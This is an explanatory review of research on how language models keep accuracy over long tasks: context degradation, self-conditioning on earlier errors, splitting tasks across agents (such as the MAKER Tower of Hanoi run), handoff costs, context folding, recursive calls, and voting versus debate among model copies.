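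### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −5, the total goes to 17 and then to 12. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes and told them to answer without writing any reasoning.

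All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. The researchers also measured the accuracy of each turn, counting an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the run went on, although every turn was equally hard, so the assumption of a constant error rate did not hold.

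To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made all the earlier answers correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of the longer context. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

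Length alone had little effect on the accuracy of larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the context were correct. But wrong earlier answers still reduced their accuracy, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer kept earlier errors from making later ones more likely. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern of its earlier answers. The thinking models also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns helped the non-thinking models too, but telling them to check their own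 answers only partly solved the problem.

The finding supports starting again in a fresh context when the old one is full of errors. But a single agent can do this by deleting its history, and thinking models may not need to, at least on this task.

The researchers also gave reasoning models many words at once and found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The last column shows the error rate implied by that length, assuming independent steps.

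| Model | Steps completed at 80 per cent success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

All four models were more than 99.8 per cent accurate per step by this calculation, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words in one turn. The task is easier than most long jobs in that a model can add the numbers in any order, but harsher in that a model gets no credit if it makes a mistake and later corrects it.

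### Length without distraction

Context degradation is the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows longer or noisier. A long context could cause errors because the model can't find the relevant text, because other text distracts it, or because of the length itself. To separate these causes, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted thousands of tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they had the model repeat the facts and the question word for word.

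Llama-3.1-8B could find the text of long problems but used it less well than the text of short ones. It recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly when they were 30,000 tokens long, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than with the short versions.

Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't remove it. The researchers then blocked attention to the filler, so that the model processed only the facts and the question, separated by a gap. When the gap was 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97 to 47 per cent. Du and colleagues link the drop to training, which leaves models better at handling some positions in a text than others.

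Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the three numbers perfectly and lost seven points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the same problems. The large losses in this experiment were therefore mostly in small open models, and even the strongest model tested is now two years old.

Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model copies out the relevant facts, then answers from that copy in a new, short prompt. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral's 7B model from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The copy adds no information but makes the facts easier to use. One model can do both steps, but the remedy works only if it copies the right facts.

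Distraction adds to the effect of length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a text and asking a question about it, changing only the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence had less in common. Chroma works on document retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it published its code so that others could check it.

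In one test, researchers asked models what was the best writing advice a person got from a college classmate. The right answer was to write every week. The researchers then added similar sentences to the text, such as one about advice from a college professor. One added sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An agent's own context could easily contain similar distractions, such as rejected plans and earlier versions of a result.

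Anchan and Sen cite similar results from NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the hidden sentence share few words. For example, to work out which character has been to Helsinki, a model has to know that the Kiasma museum is there. At 32,000 tokens, eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as much as they did on short texts, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

### How far the effect has shrunk

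In 2026, the best models became much better at finding text in a long context. In one common test, the model reads a long conversation with eight similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The table combines scores from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), CodingFleet and Willison.

| Model | Length in tokens | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
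| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. For this kind of search, context degradation has almost disappeared in the best model. But progress has been uneven, and Opus 4.7 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. A large context window doesn't guarantee that a model uses all of it well.

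Tasks that require work across the whole context are harder. In GraphWalks, the model reads a long list of links between points and has to find the points that can be reached from a given start. According to Anthropic figures reported by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. As Chroma points out, a longer list also means a larger network to search, so length isn't the only cause of these drops.

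Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, made the task harder while keeping the length roughly constant. In one version, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 128,000 tokens. The best models did well on several of the basic tasks, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added near misses, such as a run of words with one pair swapped. Most models also did worse when asked for every matching sequence instead of any one, even though the list contained only one, so the right answer was the same.

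The models could write at most 16,000 tokens in these tests, far too few to copy out the list and check it pair by pair, so part of the difficulty comes from the limited room for intermediate steps. A short program could do the task easily. But many real tasks, such as checking a long contract for contradictions, require comparisons across a whole text that no simple program can make.

Even a small remaining error rate matters if an agent has to search its context many times. If each search succeeds 96.3 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 of 20 searches succeed is only 47 per cent. This estimate is pessimistic because most searches in practice are easier than picking one of eight near-identical requests from up to a million tokens.

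Developers also avoid relying on one growing context. OpenAI says that its coding tool, Codex, used to summarise a long session whenever the context window filled up, and that each summary could leave out details such as why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

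## When cutting a long task into short pieces pays

If accuracy falls as a context grows, a designer can keep every context short by splitting the task and giving each piece to a fresh agent. But each handoff between agents can lose information, so splitting helps only if the errors it prevents outweigh the errors it causes. The most extreme test so far split a task into single steps.

### A million moves without an error

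Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure. An ordinary program runs the system, repeating the same procedure for each move:

1. The program gives a fresh copy of the model the rules, a method for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
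2. The copy writes its move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Otherwise it counts the response as a vote.
4. The program collects votes from new copies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

The prompt gives each copy of the model two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the copy moves that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the copy makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. No copy has to plan ahead or needs information about any move before the last one.

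Meyerson and colleagues calculate how large a lead the winning answer needs. Let p be the probability that a response is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong responses agree with one another. If the winner must lead by v votes, the right answer wins with probability p^v / (p^v + (1 − p)^v). The chance of getting all n steps right is therefore

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v]^(−n)

If each move were right 99.9 per cent of the time and there were no voting, a system would make about 1,049 mistakes in a million moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of a run with no mistakes, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9 per cent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, so the total cost grows in proportion to n log n.

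Before the full run, the researchers measured the error rates of several models on single moves. Small models without long reasoning did about as well as reasoning models, and their error rates stayed stable as the number of disks rose. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because its price and accuracy together saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The full run needed at least three responses per move, more than 3.1 million in total, and every move was correct.

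The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong responses that the paper prints for this move, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. Discarding long responses and badly formatted ones reduced these shared mistakes. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones.

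Meyerson and colleagues also argue that short pieces make voting affordable. If each voter handles m steps at once, two votes count as agreeing only if all m steps match. With c as the cost of one step, the total cost is about

cnv / [p^(m−1)(2p − 1)]

If p is 99 per cent, the term p^(m−1) multiplies the cost by 2.7 for pieces of 100 steps and by about 23,000 for pieces of 1,000. But the formula uses the same p for every piece length, so none of the extra cost comes from a long context. A single agent could avoid it by sampling several versions of its next step, keeping the one that wins a vote and continuing in the same context. The formula is therefore a good argument for voting often, but the case for a fresh context at each step still depends on models performing worse as their context grows.

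### Who supplied the method

*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), written mostly by researchers at the technology company Cognizant, calls its result a "multi-agent advantage", by analogy with quantum advantage, and says that no single-agent model can match it. The experiment doesn't support a claim this strong, because it compares the multi-agent system with a single model that has to write out every move itself. A single model could instead write a short program that prints the moves, as several did for 15 disks in Lawsen's trials. The same program would work for 20 disks with one number changed.

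Meyerson and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that they were testing whether a system of language models can carry out a very long series of steps, not trying to find a solution to the puzzle. That is a reasonable use of the puzzle, but it makes MAKER evidence about reliability rather than about what a single agent can compute.

The researchers also divided the task themselves and put the solving rule in every prompt, so that they could test execution separately from planning. They note that models most often suggest the same rule when nobody supplies one. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, because the next agent needs only a list of 20 disk positions and the previous move. Nobody could describe the state of a large software project or a legal dispute so completely in a few lines.

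In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the models decided how to split the task. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and a third group solved the parts. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95 per cent accuracy. A calculator does this task better, but the result shows that models can find a workable way to split a task in at least one case.

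### Context costs and handoff costs

Anchan and Sen calculate when a long context does more damage than the handoffs needed to shorten it. They define the loss of a step that fails with probability ε as g = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. The losses of a task's steps add up to a total G, and the task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

They start with the simplest case, in which the loss per step rises in a straight line with the number of tokens in the context:

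g = g₀ + λc

Here c is the number of tokens and λ is the extra loss per token. The instructions take c₀ tokens and each step adds k more. A handoff note takes s tokens, and each handoff adds a fixed loss of h for whatever the note omits or garbles.

At step t, a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context. An agent that starts at that step from a note has only c₀ + s + k. The single agent's extra loss is therefore λ[k(t − 1) − s]. Adding this up from step 2 to step L, and subtracting h for each of the L − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of a team that hands off after every step:

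(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The team does better when this is positive, which happens when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

In the imaginary ledger from earlier sections, each transaction adds 400 tokens and each note takes 300. Anchan and Sen set λ at 0.000005 and h at 0.02, so a handoff has about a 2 per cent chance of spoiling the result. The formula puts the break-even point at 21.5 transactions, so a single agent should handle ledgers of up to 21, and the team does better from 22.

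A team that hands off after every transaction pays for more handoffs than it needs. If each agent handles m steps, the cost of a handoff is spread over those steps and comes to h/m each. But the context grows within each piece, which adds about λkm/2 per step. The sum of these two costs is smallest when

m = √(2h/(λk))

This is accurate for long tasks. For the ledger it gives 4.47, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. With 100 transactions, the success rate is about 0.002 per cent for a single agent, 5 per cent for a team that hands off every time and 16 per cent for a team that works in pieces of five. Pieces of five also lower the crossover from 22 transactions to eight.

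If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, λ is zero and the team's advantage becomes −(L − 1)h. This is never positive, so however long the task, the team can at best match a single agent, and only if handoffs are free. The same holds for pieces of any length, because each step has the same loss in both designs and handoffs can only add to the team's. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion from information theory by assuming that an agent uses its context perfectly.

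The crossover therefore moves as models improve. If λ were ten times smaller and h stayed the same, a team that hands off after every transaction would need 202 transactions to overtake a single agent, and the best piece length would be about 14 transactions. Better models may also write better notes, which would lower h and move the crossover back toward shorter tasks.

The calculation also helps explain why MAKER passes on the complete position. A system with L steps and a loss of h at each handoff between them can succeed at most e^(−(L−1)h) of the time, however well its agents vote. Over roughly a million moves, a loss of one in a million per handoff would limit the success rate to 35 per cent, and ordinary summaries would lose far too much.

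In practice, accuracy may level off in very long contexts instead of falling in a straight line. Anchan and Sen prove that a team can still outperform a single agent in that case if the task is long enough, provided the total loss that a fresh agent avoids over its piece is greater than h. The gain on each step can be smaller than h because the gains add up over the piece.

### A test on ledgers

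Anchan and Sen then measured these drawbacks in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In a pilot, the model answered 100 arithmetic problems twice at each of five context lengths, with unrelated prose before each question. Each prompt began with an instruction to finish with the answer on a line in a set format.

| Tokens in context | Wrong number (per cent) | Missing answer line (per cent) |
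|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2,117 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 8,023 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 31,641 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 63,129 | 6.0 | 25.5 |

The arithmetic stayed about as accurate as before, but the model increasingly left out the required answer line. At the greatest length, 51 responses lacked that line, and 47 of them still had the right number. Someone reading the answers would therefore have little reason to divide the task, but a program that needs the exact format would fail a quarter of the time. Repeating the instruction beside the question would be simpler than adding an agent, and Anchan and Sen expect it would fix much of the problem, but they didn't test it.

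The main experiment used a task in which each step depends on earlier ones. The model had to track a ledger's running balance through deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and temporary holds. Some entries released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier and gave only its ID number, so the model had to find the amount.

The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both designs processed the same 100 ledgers at each length.

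To estimate the handoff penalty, h, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions on a separate set of ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once starting from a note. Excluding fees, 5.2 per cent of steps failed in the continued conversation and 2.0 per cent failed after a note of the standard length. The note did better because it came with a much shorter context. After correcting for length, they estimated h at 0.036, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no handoff penalty.

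The harm from a long context was much clearer. Over 17,000 steps by the single agent, the failure rate rose from 2.7 per cent with fewer than 2,000 tokens in the context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen used these measurements to predict that the team would overtake the single agent at about ten transactions, with a range of 6 to 27.

The table shows the share of ledgers on which a system got every non-fee change to the balance right and copied the balance correctly into every note. Anchan and Sen left out fees because a fee correctly calculated as a percentage of an already wrong balance would count as a new error.

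| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The team also reached the exact final balance more often, 64 per cent of the time compared with 49 per cent on the shortest ledgers, and 10 per cent compared with none on the longest. These differences are too large to be due to chance and are good evidence that short contexts helped this model on this task.

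These results are weaker evidence for the crossover. No ledger had fewer than 20 transactions, so the experiment never tested the prediction that a single agent does better on short tasks. Someone who believed that teams always win would have predicted the same three winners. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished, which makes the close match between predicted and observed rates less impressive.

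The budgets were not quite equal either. Both designs had a limit of 512 tokens per step, but the team also wrote notes that did not count towards it. On ledgers with 20 transactions, the team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, 1,611 against 806. At 100 transactions, the two wrote almost the same number because the single agent reasoned at greater length. The single agent also read ten times as much text as the team at that length. It hit the token limit on 5.1 per cent of its calls, against 0.13 per cent for the team. The team still led when the researchers excluded every ledger affected by the limit, but only 12 of the longest ledgers remained.

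The single agent never wrote notes. Listing open holds and recent amounts every five transactions might have helped it too, since it could then have found an old amount without searching thousands of tokens. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the team's advantage came from writing notes rather than from clearing the context.

### One agent with several contexts

The calculation depends on the amount of text in the context, not the number of agents, so a single agent that shortens its own context gets the same benefit.

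The simplest way to do this is compaction, where the agent summarises its context whenever the window is full, as Codex used to do. But the window may fill up in the middle of a subtask, when the agent still needs the details.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose where to divide the task. When the agent reaches a subtask that needs a lot of reading, such as a web search, it opens a branch that starts with everything in the main context. When the subtask is done, the agent writes a short message about the result and the system deletes the rest of the branch, so information is lost only if the message leaves it out.

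The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to work this way. They tested it on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. All the systems in the table use the same base model and were trained with reinforcement learning.

| System | Context window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (per cent) | SWE-bench Verified (per cent) |
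|---|---|---|---|
| One growing context | 327,000 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Compaction | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, same training method | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding, training with extra rewards | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

With the same training method, folding and one long context scored about the same; the 2.7-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus amounts to four questions. Folding's larger lead came from rewards that discouraged the agent from doing lengthy work in the main context or straying from a subtask. Before any reinforcement learning, folding scored lower than the long context on both tests, so an agent may have to learn when to cut a task before cutting improves its accuracy. The clearest benefit of folding is that it did as well as the long context with a window a tenth of the size.

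A team could still save time by working on several subtasks at once, which an agent that opens one branch at a time can't do. Sun and colleagues trained a version of the agent that could run branches in parallel. It read more web pages, 110 on average against 80, but scored about the same, at 61.3 per cent. They suggest that these questions depend more on following one line of search than on covering many.

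In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep even the user's input out of the model's context. Their system stores the input as a variable in a Python program and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for reading parts of it. The model writes code to search the text, split it and call a language model on any number of the pieces. The results go into other variables, so they don't fill the context either. The models it calls can also make calls of their own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares these nested calls to a stack, in which the model reads only the top item.

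Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with calls to the smaller GPT-5 mini. In one test, the model had to answer multi-hop questions about 1,000 documents. In another, it had to classify nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and combine the results. In a harder version of that test, it had to compare nearly every pair of entries.

| Method | Documents, 6–11 million tokens | List, 131,000 tokens | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
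|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole input | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code with three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the documents, a single agent that could run code but not call other copies got most of the gain. A coding agent called OpenCode scored higher, at 94.0, when the documents were in a file. On the list, the gain came from calls to other copies, because code can search for keywords but can't determine what a sentence is about. Compaction failed on the pairs because it discards details that a later comparison needs. The list and pairs tests are small, with 50 and 20 questions respectively.

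On the list, one level of calls also cost more, averaging $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 when GPT-5 read the whole input.

These results support the claim that in 2025 a model often did better when it didn't have to hold everything in a single context. They are also evidence against the idea that a long task needs a team of specialists with separate roles, because in every case one model, or a smaller version of it, did the work, and it often chose where to split the task.

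Deeper nesting has been less reliable than Yang and colleagues' theory might suggest. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, going from one level of calls to three raised the score on the documents from 44.7 to 68.7 but lowered it on the list from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to coding errors by the model that spread to the deeper calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and a steep rise in token use.

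How a model divides a task can matter more than whether it is able to divide it. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. The model solved 38.7 per cent of the problems when working directly and 50.6 per cent when using code and calls to itself. Its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent. When the researchers added hints about how to divide each kind of problem, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 per cent and the overall score to 65.6 per cent.

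## Voting and debate among copies of a model

Repetition gives every agent the same question and combines their answers, so unlike decomposition, it doesn't require finding a good way to divide the task. MAKER combines the two methods by having several copies of a model vote on each move. Repetition and decomposition need to be tested separately, because a team that seems to succeed by cooperating may be succeeding because of repetition.

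### Three ways to combine answers

Self-consistency runs one model several times on the same question and takes the most common answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its chains of thought differ between runs. The runs exchange no messages, so a team whose members communicate ought to beat self-consistency before anyone attributes the team's results to teamwork.

A debate begins in the same way, but each copy then reads the others' answers along with its own and writes a revised answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes a vote.

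Mixture-of-agents arranges the model calls in layers. In the first layer, several proposers answer the question. In each middle layer, the proposers read all the answers from the layer just before and write improved ones. They don't see answers from any earlier layer, so their contexts stay about the same length however many layers there are. In the last layer, a single aggregator reads the latest answers and writes the final one.

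Suppose five copies of a model multiply 17 by 24, and three get 408 while two get 398. A majority vote, the method called self-consistency, returns 408, which is right. In a debate, the two copies with the wrong answer might correct it, or their working might lead the others to switch to 398. An aggregator could choose either answer, depending on which has the more convincing working. Self-consistency takes five calls to the model here, and a debate with two rounds of revision takes 15.

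### What a vote can and can't remove

Suppose an odd number of copies vote, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the wrong copies give the same answer, so the vote fails when more than half of the copies are wrong. For three copies, this happens with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, show that when ε is below one half, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

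exp(−2N(½ − ε)²)

If copies of a model err independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that a majority vote is wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If each copy is wrong 40 per cent of the time, 500 votes bring the error below 0.005 per cent. But if each copy has a 60 per cent chance of making the same mistake, voting makes things worse. A single copy is right 40 per cent of the time, while a majority of 101 copies is right only about 2 per cent of the time. When wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can get the most votes even if most copies are wrong.

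Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they often fail on the same questions. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a common-shock model. With probability ρ, all the copies share a single result, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two copies is then exactly ρ, and the vote fails with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ) × (the failure rate with independent errors)

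Adding copies shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the error rate can't fall below ρε. The table uses Anchan and Sen's illustrative values, ε = 0.055 and ρ = 0.12, which give a minimum error rate of 0.0066, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Copies | Wrong votes if errors are independent (per cent) | Wrong votes with a common shock (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
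| 3 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.66 |

With shared errors, five copies get most of the possible benefit, and the next six add almost nothing.

Real errors needn't follow this pattern. More generally, each question can have its own error rate. With enough copies, a vote returns the answer that a single copy gives more than half the time, so the floor is the share of questions on which that answer is wrong. If a model is wrong 90 per cent of the time on one question in 20 and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, its average error rate is about 5.5 per cent, and no amount of voting can bring it below 5 per cent.

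Anchan and Sen prove that the correlation between copies sets a maximum for the floor, though correlation alone doesn't determine it. For their example values, the floor can't exceed 3.1 per cent, whatever form the dependence takes.

### Many attempts or one longer one

A single agent could use the same budget to think for longer. Anchan and Sen compare N attempts of b tokens each with one attempt of Nb tokens. Longer thinking also reaches a floor, the error rate that remains however many tokens the model uses. They prove that for large enough N, the method with the lower floor has the lower error rate. Under the common-shock model, this is voting when ρε is less than the floor for longer thinking.

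In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, which uses hypothetical numbers, a single attempt is wrong 16.1 per cent of the time, and unlimited thinking would lower this to 8 per cent. Voting has the lower error rate in the long run if the correlation is below 0.08/0.161, or about 0.5. Voting can lower the error rate to 3.2 per cent at a correlation of 0.2, but only to 12.9 per cent at 0.8. Anchan and Sen have not yet measured how far unlimited thinking would lower any real model's error rate.

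On some tasks, voting among many short attempts does not improve accuracy. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a task in which the model reads a shuffled list of links between points and has to determine which of two destinations connects to a given start. They assume that each written step reveals the neighbours of one point. If the links form two separate paths, each 20 links long, 19 steps are always enough to find the answer. With nine steps or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 50 per cent. A vote among a thousand nine-step attempts is then no better than a coin toss, because none of the attempts contains information about which destination is correct.

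Their main theorem covers a harder case, in which a short attempt may be long enough to reach the destination. Each of the route's many stages offers a short path and one twice as long, and an explorer working outwards from the start can't tell which is which. With 200 stages, an attempt limited to 1.2 times the steps of the shortest route is right at most 50.25 per cent of the time. Raising that to two-thirds by voting would take about 7,500 attempts. A single attempt twice as long is right at least 98 per cent of the time. With 400 stages, voting would need more than a billion short attempts to match one long attempt.

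These figures depend on the assumption about what a written step can reveal, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments but don't prove. They do prove a weaker result about transformers themselves. If TC0, the class of fixed-depth threshold circuits, doesn't contain every problem in L, then no vote among a polynomial number of constant-length chains can do reliably better than chance on this task as the task grows. A threshold gate can count votes, so adding a vote to many shallow circuits produces another shallow circuit.

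In one set of experiments, a small transformer trained to search systematically solved every five-stage puzzle. The same network trained to write only the shortest route solved none in a single attempt. It seemed to guess at each junction, which would find the shortest route about once in 768 attempts. Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance on a similar puzzle, and voting helped little below that length. Once the reasoning chains were long enough, using tokens for extra attempts helped more than making each chain longer.

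This is a strong argument against replacing necessary steps with votes, but not against every team. Agents that pass partial results to each other could follow the route in stages, much as the prefix-sum team did with parity.

The longest chain is also not necessarily the best one. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains that a model wrote for the same mathematics question. On average, the shortest was 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one, depending on the model, and the longest was clearly less accurate. These chains ended when the model was ready to answer, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues cut theirs off. A chain may be long because the model is having difficulty, even when the model needs a minimum number of steps.

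### An advantage that grows with depth

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a team's relative advantage over a single agent grows without limit as the number of steps in a task increases. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of steps, and its width w, the number of separate skills each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, it gets a step right with probability s = q^w and the whole task right with probability s^d.

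A team has N agents and an aggregator. Whenever at least one agent has the right answer, the aggregator picks it with probability r. The team's success rate, in the form that the proofs use, is

[r(1 − (1 − s)^N)]^d

(The printed definition applies r once to the whole task instead of at every step.) The relative gain is the team's success rate divided by the single agent's, minus one:

[r(1 − (1 − s)^N) / s]^d − 1

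If the fraction inside the brackets is greater than one, the gain grows exponentially with depth. As width grows, the gain levels off at (rN)^d − 1.

Suppose a single agent gets 90 per cent of steps right, and a team has three agents and an aggregator with r = 0.95. On a ten-step task, the single agent succeeds 35 per cent of the time and the team 59 per cent. On a 100-step task, the team is about 200 times as likely to succeed, but it succeeds only 0.5 per cent of the time. As tasks get longer, the team's relative advantage grows without limit while its chance of success approaches zero.

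The proof also depends on three favourable assumptions. First, the agents must make independent errors. Tang and colleagues argue that each agent writes its final answer separately, but by then the agents have read one another's answers, and they all run on the same model. Second, the aggregator must be good at recognising a right answer, even when only one agent has it. If r were 0.90 in the example, the team would do slightly worse than a single agent at every depth. Third, the extra calls must not count against the team, which makes N attempts at every step while the single agent makes one.

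Under the formula, the team can also combine a correct first step from one agent with a correct second step from another. In the debates that Tang and colleagues tested, agents write complete answers and the aggregator summarises them at the end. If the aggregator can only choose one complete answer, the team is at most rN times as likely to succeed as a single agent (2.85 times in the example), however deep the task.

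Anchan and Sen point out that the single agent in this model doesn't get worse as its context grows, and that no agent hands work to another. The theorem is therefore about repetition, although researchers often cite it to support decomposition. As with MAKER's votes, a single agent could get the same benefit by sampling each step several times.

Tang and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen-2.5-32B on 900 arithmetic problems and 2,500 writing tasks, which required fitting 4 to 20 keywords from various occupations into the same number of sentences. The debating teams' advantage grew with task complexity, and depth increased it more than width did. In writing, teams and single agents scored within about 5 per cent of each other on quality, but single agents more often broke a rule, such as by leaving out a keyword. The single agent produced only one chain of thought, with no vote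 or second draft, so these tests can't show how much the debate itself contributed.

### Whether debate improves on a vote

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate by measuring a team's accuracy before and after the agents talked. They also offered a mathematical explanation for their results.

In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and, on average, chooses answers in proportion to those weights. In every round, the agent looks at the latest answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time it appears. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average, three of the five give the right answer, so the weights become 9 and 6 and the chance stays at 60 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if all five are right and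 falls to 47 per cent if only one is, but averaged over all possible outcomes it remains 60 per cent.

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's expected belief stays the same in every round of debate if the average belief among the agents it can see equals its own. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

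The proof depends heavily on the assumption that agents update their beliefs by counting answers and ignoring the reasons given for them, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad guess. If language models can recognise a good argument, debate could favour the truth, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

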